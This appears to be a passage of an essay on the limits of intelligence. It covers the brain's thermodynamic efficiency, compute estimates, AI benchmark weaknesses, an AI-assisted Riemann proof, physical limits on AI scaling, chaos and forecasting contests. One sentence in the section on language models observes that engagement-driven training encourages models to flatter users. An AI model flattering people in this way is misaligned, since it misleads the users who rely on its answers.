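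Cannell estimates that the brain is about 10 to 100 times wider than it needs to be, but argues that a smaller one would overheat. By his calculation, a brain ten times narrower with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. But his formula is for an object that loses heat only by radiation. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a critical reply to Cannell, points out that brains and chips lose heat mostly through contact with something cooler, such as blood or a heat sink. Cannell replied that a smaller surface would still carry away less heat. He is probably right that a smaller brain would be difficult to cool, but the figure of 1,180 kelvin is not a reliable guide to how difficult.

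### One order of magnitude or six

In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He reasoned that a neuron uses a lot of energy to get ready to fire again, because it has to pump thousands of ions through its membrane all along its fibres. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and calls it completely wrong. For three main reasons, he thinks the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional computer of its size.

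**Reliable bits.** A stored bit needs an energy barrier to stop random motion from flipping it. The chance that it flips is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E is only kT ln 2, which is about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), the chance is one half and the bit is useless. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts reduces the chance to about 2 per cent, and one of 1 electronvolt reduces it to about one in 10^17. Ordinary computers dissipate all of this energy when they erase a bit, so Cannell estimates that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times Landauer's figure of kT ln 2.

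A synapse roughly multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, and the number of ions that flow is an analog measure of the result. If N ions flow on average, the number varies randomly by about √N, which is 1/√N of the total. Telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they need more than 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell's own figure is closer to 100,000 ions, which he notes matches estimates of how many actually flow.

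Cannell treats a wire or axon as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to receive a bit and pass it on. Each tile uses between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt per bit. He assumes the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, carrying an average of ten bits a second. The wiring would therefore use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

He estimates that the synapses also need 0.1 to 1 watt, which brings the total minimum to 0.2 to 2 watts. He puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the minimum. With the usual figure of 20 watts, it would be 10 to 100 times the minimum.

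The synaptic part of this estimate depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus that put the average precision of synapses at around 5 bits. Five bits make 32 levels, which need only about 1,000 ions, or 1/64 of the energy that 8 bits need. He argues, reasonably, that the most precise synapses would still use most of the energy, but then the estimate depends on how many of them there are.

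### Recovering the energy

A writer called DaemonicSigil replied in April 2023 with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which disputes each of Cannell's three reasons.

The first objection is that a machine doesn't have to throw away the energy of a barrier. The barrier only has to be high while the machine needs the bit. After that, the machine can lower it slowly and recover most of the energy used to raise it. It can then push the bit to 0, which takes about kT ln 2, and raise the barrier again. DaemonicSigil later simulated a similar process that erased a bit using about 0.81 kT, 17 per cent above Landauer's limit, with a one in 10^15 chance of failure. The usual method of forcing the bit over the barrier used about 20 kT. The lower-energy method was slow, though, and Cannell disputed whether the model had counted all the energy used to move the barrier.

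DaemonicSigil also points out that physics doesn't require a mind to multiply using large numbers of ions. A digital device that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded them would erase at most 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, this would take at most 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less than 6,000 electronvolts. This limit is correct, but an ordinary digital multiplier would use far more energy because it also discards many intermediate results. Getting close to the limit would require reversible logic inside the multiplier.

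As for wiring, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space at a constant speed, which carries its data any distance without using energy. A good enough machine could even recover the energy that set the drive moving. Cannell had acknowledged that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss, but he considered both impractical for the short connections that make up most of a brain or chip. DaemonicSigil replies that this is an argument about engineering, and that calling it a thermodynamic limit makes it sound much more certain than it is.

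Cannell accepted part of this. When a commenter said that Cannell often left out the word "conventional", he agreed that he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". But he said he had always meant that, and that reversible computers might never be practical at room temperature on Earth. He also insisted that Yudkowsky had been writing about conventional computing too, since pumping ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with a reversible machine. This seems a weak reading of Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky compared the brain with "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", and he could have mentioned pumping ions simply to explain why the brain is so far above that limit.

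### A cable that beats the limit

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, then offered a prize for checking the physics. In his announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that the appeal to reversible computing hadn't convinced him, because Cannell had excluded such machines from the start.

One participant tested the claim about wires against an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable. Of a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts reach the far end and the cable loses the other 0.906 watts as heat. With normal electrical noise, the standard capacity formula gives about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore 0.906 / (160 billion × 100,000 millimetres), or about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lowest figure for a wire was nearly 200 times higher, at about 10^-14 joules per bit per millimetre.

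Cannell answered that real equipment with such cables uses considerably more energy than this calculation suggests, and that the cables are far thicker than anything that could connect neurons or transistors. Both points are fair. The cable shows that the minimum doesn't apply to wires in general, but not how to build a thin wire that goes below it.

The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) writes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be strong enough to stand out from the noise in a chip's thin wires. But ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers use that voltage for the wires too. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about 500,000 times, or (500 / 0.7)², as much energy in their wires as they need to in principle.

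Byrnes describes several possible remedies, such as tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or mechanical switches that respond to much lower voltages. He thinks the physics is sound but doesn't expect commercial chips to use them soon. He also rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next, because in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once.

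Cannell's best evidence for his model was that it roughly predicts how much energy real chips lose in their wires. Byrnes gets about the same number from the chips' use of 500 millivolts, and considers the model's match with real chips a coincidence. Byrnes's explanation is better because it uses the standard formulas for wires and also shows how the loss could be lower. But the tiles in Cannell's model fit axons somewhat better than wires, because an axon renews its pulse as the pulse travels.

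The contest drew more than a hundred comments. Gietelink Oldenziel was very sympathetic to Cannell at first, but by the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He called himself a layman, so his change of mind is only weak evidence about the physics, but it is some evidence because he had initially favoured Cannell and followed the technical arguments closely.

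Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what a synaptic event has to do. The brain runs on 20 watts and has 10^14 synaptic events a second, so it uses about 1.2 million electronvolts per event.

| What each synaptic event requires | Least energy in electronvolts | Brain's use as a multiple of this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 | 70 million |
| Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers | 0.32 | 4 million |
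| The same multiplication with ions | 6,000 | 200 |
| Multiplication with ions, plus Cannell's higher figure for wiring | 70,000 | 20 |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls between the figures for digital and ion-based multiplication. So his figure is reasonable if we compare the brain with what physics allows, and Cannell's is reasonable if we compare it with a device that works much as neurons do. The first comparison is better for judging how far brains fall short of possible minds, though it includes machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

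### What an efficient brain would leave open

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional device could do what the brain's synapses do for much less energy, a mind could still use less energy than the brain by needing fewer operations. For example, a machine that looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking each entry in turn needs about 500,000 checks on average, while one that repeatedly halves the list needs about 20. The 20-check machine could use less energy overall even if it wasted 99.99 per cent of its energy and the other machine wasted none.

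Cannell and Yudkowsky both use the efficiency of the brain's hardware to judge its software. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution left neurons so far from their physical limits, it is unlikely to have perfected general intelligence, which is much newer. Cannell argues that a process that produced such efficient hardware probably produced efficient software too. Yudkowsky's point about age seems stronger, because animals have relied on neurons for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning only recently. Neither argument is direct evidence about how people think.

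Cannell does have some direct evidence about vision. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what is in a picture. Each step in the brain takes about a hundredth of a second, so there is time for only about 10 to 100 steps in a row, and it would be hard to do the job in many fewer. He argues that the same holds for other abilities, since the parts of the cortex that handle vision are built like the rest. But a short chain of steps may still involve far more neurons than necessary, and evolution had a very long time to improve vision. For newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, Cannell himself says the case that brains are inefficient is "quite strong".

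The brain's efficiency also doesn't limit how large a mind can be. The brain runs on 20 watts because our ancestors could find only so much food, and no law of physics stops a larger mind from using more. A megawatt would supply 50,000 brains at the same efficiency, though signals would take longer to travel between the parts of a single mind that size. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* compares birds with jet planes. A bird may need less energy per kilometre, but a jet flies faster and carries hundreds of people.

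Cannell expects digital minds to surpass human ones, and thinks their greatest advantage will probably be "just raw speed". He made his argument about efficiency against Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI would rewrite its own software, quickly become far more efficient on the same hardware, and then build something better still. If the brain is close to the efficiency limit for conventional hardware, there is less room for that kind of sudden gain.

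### Enough computing is not the least computing

A related mistake is to treat an estimate of the brain's computing power as the amount that its abilities require. The most thorough estimate is in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a computer does per second, and used several methods:

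- **Mechanisms.** Estimate how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's signals in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
- **Functions.** Take a part of the brain whose work computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. He gave this less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.
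- **Energy.** Use Landauer's limit to set a maximum. If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation that a computer would need, then 20 watts can't support the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

He also briefly considered a method based on how much information moves around the brain. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match human performance, and less than 10 per cent likely that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He stressed that the science was far from settled. A computer would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which could be very hard to create.

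These are estimates of how much computing is enough. Carlsmith says that none of the methods directly shows the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's. For example, a person might take five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. A computer imitating the person's brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 3 × 10^17 operations in that time, while a pocket calculator needs a few thousand at most. Multiplication is an extreme case because brains are badly suited to it, and the saving for recognising a face or planning a journey could be far smaller. Nobody knows the minimum for those tasks, and we can't work it out by measuring the brain's energy use or its synapses.

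## Where current AI designs stand and how much room they have left

The brain used to be the only system that could recognise thousands of faces, plan a journey and prove a theorem. AI systems can now do all three with a different design. But the two kinds of mind aren't fully independent, because people wrote most of what AI systems first learned from.

### The jungle and the upvote

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy argued that the space of intelligences is large and that all animals together occupy a point or "a little cloud" in it, because the same kind of optimisation shaped them all. An animal has a body to keep alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection favoured fear, anger and a drive to reproduce. Social species also use much of their brainpower to work out what others are thinking.

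Language models developed under different pressures from brains. Learning to predict human text makes them imitators that can continue almost any kind of document. Karpathy thinks that later training, which rewards them for solving problems, inclines them to guess what a task is testing. Companies also try versions on many users and favour the ones that bring people back each day, which encourages flattery. None of these pressures requires a model to keep itself alive, and Solé and colleagues mark this gap in agency on their map.

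Karpathy expects this history to produce uneven abilities. He thinks animals face more pressure to be good at everything, because failing at any task can kill them, whereas nothing happens to a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". This seems only half right, because animals were selected only for solving the problems of their own way of life. Being unable to add doesn't kill a squirrel, for example, and animals' abilities outside their way of life are very uneven too.

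### Does human text keep AI near the human dot?

Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but he thinks their training on human writing complicates that description. One might conclude that a system trained to imitate people can't differ much from them.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "2,773 = 47 × 59" by choosing 47 and 59 and multiplying them, but a network given only "2,773 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. Text also records weather, chess games and chemical reactions, so a good predictor has to model some of the world as well as the people who describe it. When training moves to reinforcement learning, a correct proof earns the reward whether or not any person would have thought of it. Human text probably has a lot of influence on the concepts a model starts with, and less on which of its abilities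 end up strong.

### Mugs without steam

The mistakes models make are more direct evidence. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy and that a leading AI system would look absurd getting wrong. They kept a question only if at least one model on their panel had failed it. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original.

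Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

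Some drop is inevitable when a model must get all 16 answers right. If it had a 97 per cent chance of being right each time, and its errors were independent, it would succeed only 0.97^16 = 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because errors tend to recur on the same few questions. People would do worse on the stricter measure too. On the original questions, individual people were right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Nobody asked people to answer each question and its variants four times, so the test doesn't show whether people or the best models are more reliable.

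The kinds of question that people find hard tend to be easier for models, and vice versa. Across 19 kinds, the correlation between the two difficulty rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed. Models almost always solved logical deduction problems, where people did worst. Models were among their least accurate when counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. People also made some odd mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. The comparison is loose, because people answered a larger set of candidate questions than the models did. Still, we wouldn't expect this pattern if learning from human text made a mind work like a human one.

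The influence of human text is easier to see in 8 per cent of the wrong answers. In these, the model accepted a false premise, or answered the familiar version of a riddle even though the question differed in a key detail.

The models also resemble one another. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three. The models came from three competing companies, so current AI systems may form a small cluster of their own in the space of possible minds.

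Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about pictures, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported a much larger gap on 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of them, while three people averaged 96 per cent. A person can keep looking back at different parts of a picture, but many networks convert it into numbers once and work from those, so they probably can't easily recover a detail lost at that stage.

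This weakness is shrinking quickly. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31 per cent on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 90 per cent. Such large gains between neighbouring versions suggest that much of the problem was in the training, though the companies may also have changed the designs.

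### Fixed steps and fixed weights

Some limits come more directly from the design. A standard language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it passes each one through a fixed stack of layers. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 200 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. It does the same amount of work whether the next token is the end of a common word or the answer to a hard sum. The number of layers also limits how many steps the model can take in a row, so a model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps per token.

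Written reasoning loosens this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 100,000 steps in a row. The child playing the doubling game used paper in the same way. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure without written reasoning and 45 per cent with plenty of it.

How much extra reasoning helps depends on the task. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision questions. Writing out a running total prevents slips in a long sum, but it doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. Some experimental networks add computation in another way, by running the same layers several times before producing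 each token.

Another limit is that a model's weights usually stay frozen after training, whereas a brain changes its connections all day. Karpathy says a language model boots up from fixed weights, processes its tokens "and then dies". A model can follow a manual that was not in its training data if the manual is in its current input, but this doesn't change its weights. Even if it spends a day finding its way around a company's old software, it starts the next session from the same weights. Letting models write notes and search them later partly remedies this. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills, just as a book is of limited help in learning to ride a bicycle. Some newer designs go further and adjust a small part of the network while it runs.

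The models also need a great deal of data. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Large language models typically learn from more than ten trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much. But this comparison leaves out what the person sees. At 16 bits per token, ten trillion tokens come to 1.6 × 10^14 bits, which the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit in about 28 hours. Most of those bits repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier, so we can't tell from the raw totals whether people or models learn more from the same amount of information. Practice problems that a computer can mark reduce the need for human text, but a model may still need a huge number of these problems.

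Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI designs because so many have proved wrong in the last ten years. But in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he makes an exception for claims about continual learning and data efficiency. He wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level in these two areas, though he also thinks it plausible that both could get there within a few years.

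### A proof before an explanation

Despite these limits, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

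The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is about 3,100 too high. The hypothesis guarantees that this error is less than about 92,000. In general, it implies that the error for primes up to x can't grow much faster than the square root of x.

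Progress had been hard to see from outside. In August, Anthropic reported that an attempt to prove the hypothesis with Claude had failed but produced a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier, but the proof came three months later.

Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof of that version relies on a polynomial being zero several times over at the same point, which differentiation can detect. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed using a chain of operations called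 theta lifts in place of the repeated zeros. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, so for primes up to a million it has about 1,000. Alpöge says that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof.

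The result is strong evidence that human mathematicians were not near the limit of what a mind can do, but AI did not produce it alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that it seems to have needed an expert guide, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison of Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

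Torres also reports that a number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of one of the main fields it uses. This breadth looks a lot like the advantage Wolfram expected from a larger brain, which could connect subjects that no one person has time to learn. We can't tell from this whether Claude had any idea of a kind that people can't form.

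When he announced the proof, Alpöge didn't fully understand it. He released only the code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten bits a second, reading it would take about 580 days without sleep. He expects much shorter arguments to follow fairly quickly. If they do, the proof will have been out of reach for people but not beyond their understanding, so it won't support the idea of cognitive closure.

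### Twelve orders of magnitude of software

Success in mathematics shows that current AI can go beyond what people have done, but not how much further it could go. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates this using effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. If a new program needs half as much computing to get the same result, effective compute has doubled.

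To estimate how much software could improve, Forethought starts with a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10^24 operations. This fits Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, since 30 years is about 10^9 seconds. Forethought then assumes that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. If GPT-6 were about as capable as a person, the brain would have learned as much with 10^5 times less computing, which would leave room for software to become at least 10^5 times more efficient.

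Brains aren't the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new, and evolution was a blind search under tight biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms, for a total of 9 to 15.

The GPT-6 figure of 10^29 operations was a guess made before the model existed. At Forethought's own figure for chips, about 10^13 operations per joule, that many operations would take 10^16 joules, or a gigawatt (roughly the output of a nuclear reactor) for 116 days with every chip running at its peak. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time below their peak, so the GPT-6 that OpenAI released in 2026 may well have used less. If it used 10^28 operations, the software estimate falls by one order of magnitude.

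The comparison with a single human lifetime is a more serious problem, because no one person knows law, medicine, number theory and dozens of languages. If it would take 1,000 people to cover what a large model knows, the fair comparison is 1,000 lifetimes, or 10^27 operations. The brain's lead over a model trained with 10^29 operations then shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two.

One could also object that the count leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain for learning. But everything a baby inherits in its DNA fits in about three billion genetic letters, which is less than a gigabyte. Software could in principle start with a similar advantage, although someone would have to work out what to include.

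The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are the most speculative part, since they rest largely on people's guesses about how big each gain might be. With a gain of 4 orders of magnitude, a machine could learn what a person learns in 30 years using about a day's worth of a brain's computing. This seems possible, given how much of those 30 years goes on sleep and repetition. With a gain of 10, it would need only a tenth of a second's worth, or 10^14 operations. A network with as many connections as the brain could use each connection only once during all its learning. A much smaller network might need only that many operations, but it's hard to see how it could learn everything an adult knows.

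### Chips and sunlight

Forethought measures chip efficiency in operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one must erase at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. The present kind of chip can improve by only about two of those orders of magnitude.

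On Carlsmith's rough estimate, the brain manages about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, only five times as many as a modern chip.

Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption, because ordinary multipliers discard many more bits. Cannell also estimates that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy. If each operation erased 500 bits at that energy, the limit would be 2,500 times lower, leaving room for about three orders of magnitude of improvement. Gains beyond that would require some form of reversible computing. A fully reversible machine might even exceed Forethought's limit, as the note points out.

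Energy is the limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the total supply by about 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or five orders of magnitude rounded down. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine, for a total of 14.

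The figure for the Sun is the best grounded, because astronomers know how much energy it gives off. The figure for Earth is physically possible, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing it. The world uses about 3.4 terawatts of electricity on average. To supply 3,000 times as much with solar panels that convert 20 per cent of sunlight, people would have to cover all the land and about a third of the oceans. Panels on 1 per cent of the land would supply about 16 times today's electricity. With the hundredfold increase in AI's share, AI would get about three orders of magnitude more electricity than it does today.

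The table compares Forethought's estimates with a deliberately cautious set. The cautious software estimate uses 10^28 operations for GPT-6, 1,000 human lifetimes for the comparison, and the low end of the range for the extra gains.

| Source of progress | Forethought, orders of magnitude | Cautious assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 5 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 3 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 3 |
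| Total | 23 | 11 |

With all the Sun's energy, Forethought's total rises to 32 orders of magnitude. Even the cautious total is a factor of 100 billion, so physical limits probably won't stop AI in the near future.

### What the extra computing would buy

Effective compute doesn't measure ability, so 23 orders of magnitude more would not make a mind 10^23 times as clever. In the travelling salesman problem, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer that can now manage 60 cities could manage only about 136 with that much more compute. Other problems might go from hopeless to routine with the same increase. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning effort greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's results in mathematics but hardly helped it with pictures, though both kinds of question were easy for people.

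The AI Futures Project instead measures the distance against differences in ability between people. It defines a superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is closer to what most people mean by ability, and it doesn't assume that every tenfold increase in computing is worth the same. But it still requires an estimate of how much computing such a lead would take. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does this by first estimating how good AI systems would be at AI research and then converting that into general ability, and it describes the conversion as very rough.

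## Would a much more capable mind achieve much more?

Even if someone built a system that met the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, its extra ability might make little difference. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child already plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could only match the child. Some sceptics think many tasks people care about leave a better mind almost as little room to improve on what humans do. They argue that the world is too unpredictable, that experts are already close to the best possible result, or that progress mostly depends on things other than thinking.

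### Twelve bounces

A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts looked at whether chaos would limit a superintelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius, placed at least 5 centimetres apart. The table has no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the bumpers for as long as possible.

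If we misjudge the ball's path by a small distance d, the ball hits the bumper at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different direction. The angle of the surface is off by at least d/R, where R is the bumper's radius, and the bounce doubles this to 2d/R. When the ball has crossed the gap L to the next bumper, it is off course by at least 2dL/R, which is 5d with these measurements. After N bounces, the error is at least 5^N × d.

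An error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a bumper, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

Better measurement helps very little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre could follow the ball for three bounces. One a million times more accurate could follow it for only 11. Errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so they grow a millionfold in log(10^6) / log(5) = 8.6 bounces.

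Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit on precision, partly because of the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. This seems too strict for an 80-gram steel ball. The principle alone would allow a precision of about 10^-17 metres, which is ten million times finer. But the extra precision would make only ten more bounces predictable, so the mistake hardly matters.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey physics. They write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the same place's past weather. More thinking can't recover what the measurements missed. (This differs from Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which limits shortcuts even when we know the starting point exactly.) Averages are often easier to predict. Nobody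 can know today whether it will rain in Paris on 9 March, but we can look up the usual rainfall for March. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

People may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes that we can predict some human behaviour long in advance. For instance, almost everyone who is healthy today will eat something tomorrow.

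### Steering without predicting

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same argument would rule out much of what humans have achieved, since chaos limits human planning too and people still built cities and aeroplanes. Chaos would stop a better mind from getting much further only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and there is no good reason to think they have. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson, who say that many tasks probably leave a lot of room above human ability.

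The better reply is that a mind can often control a system it can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but it stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

The same can work for pinball. Suppose a machine could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce, so that it set out for the next bumper no more than a tenth of a millimetre off course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the machine corrected it again. The ball could stay between the bumpers indefinitely, and the machine would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead.

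People also avoid chaos or build something more predictable. Heninger points out that professional pinball players mostly stay away from the bumpers. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. A farmer who can't predict hail can build a greenhouse.

Chaos is a strong argument against very long-range forecasts but a much weaker one against achieving things. Steering a chaotic system still takes sensors, power and quick access to the system, so a mind that could calculate exactly how to divert a hurricane might have no way to push the air.

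### The best possible forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people are already near the limit at some important tasks. They think the most notable human weakness is speed, which matters in chess but not in most of life. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also set an unusually high standard by comparing AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than those people.

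They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", error that nobody can avoid because events are partly random.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes this idea precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

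0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

A forecaster who says 60 per cent averages 0.22. A perfect forecaster averages 0.21, so there is almost nothing to gain.

But the 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. If someone with better information could divide a large group of such events into two halves, one with a 90 per cent chance and the other with 50 per cent, they would average 0.17, below the supposed minimum. Nobody knows the irreducible error for an election, although we can calculate it for a coin toss.

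#### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has tested people and AI on the same questions. Between January and April, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records, answered 99 of these questions. They had three days per question and could confer. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of ten bots, chosen for their results on the other questions.

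The bots' score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 57 per cent and the professionals gave it 70 per cent, the bots score about −20. The Summer 2026 result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
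| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

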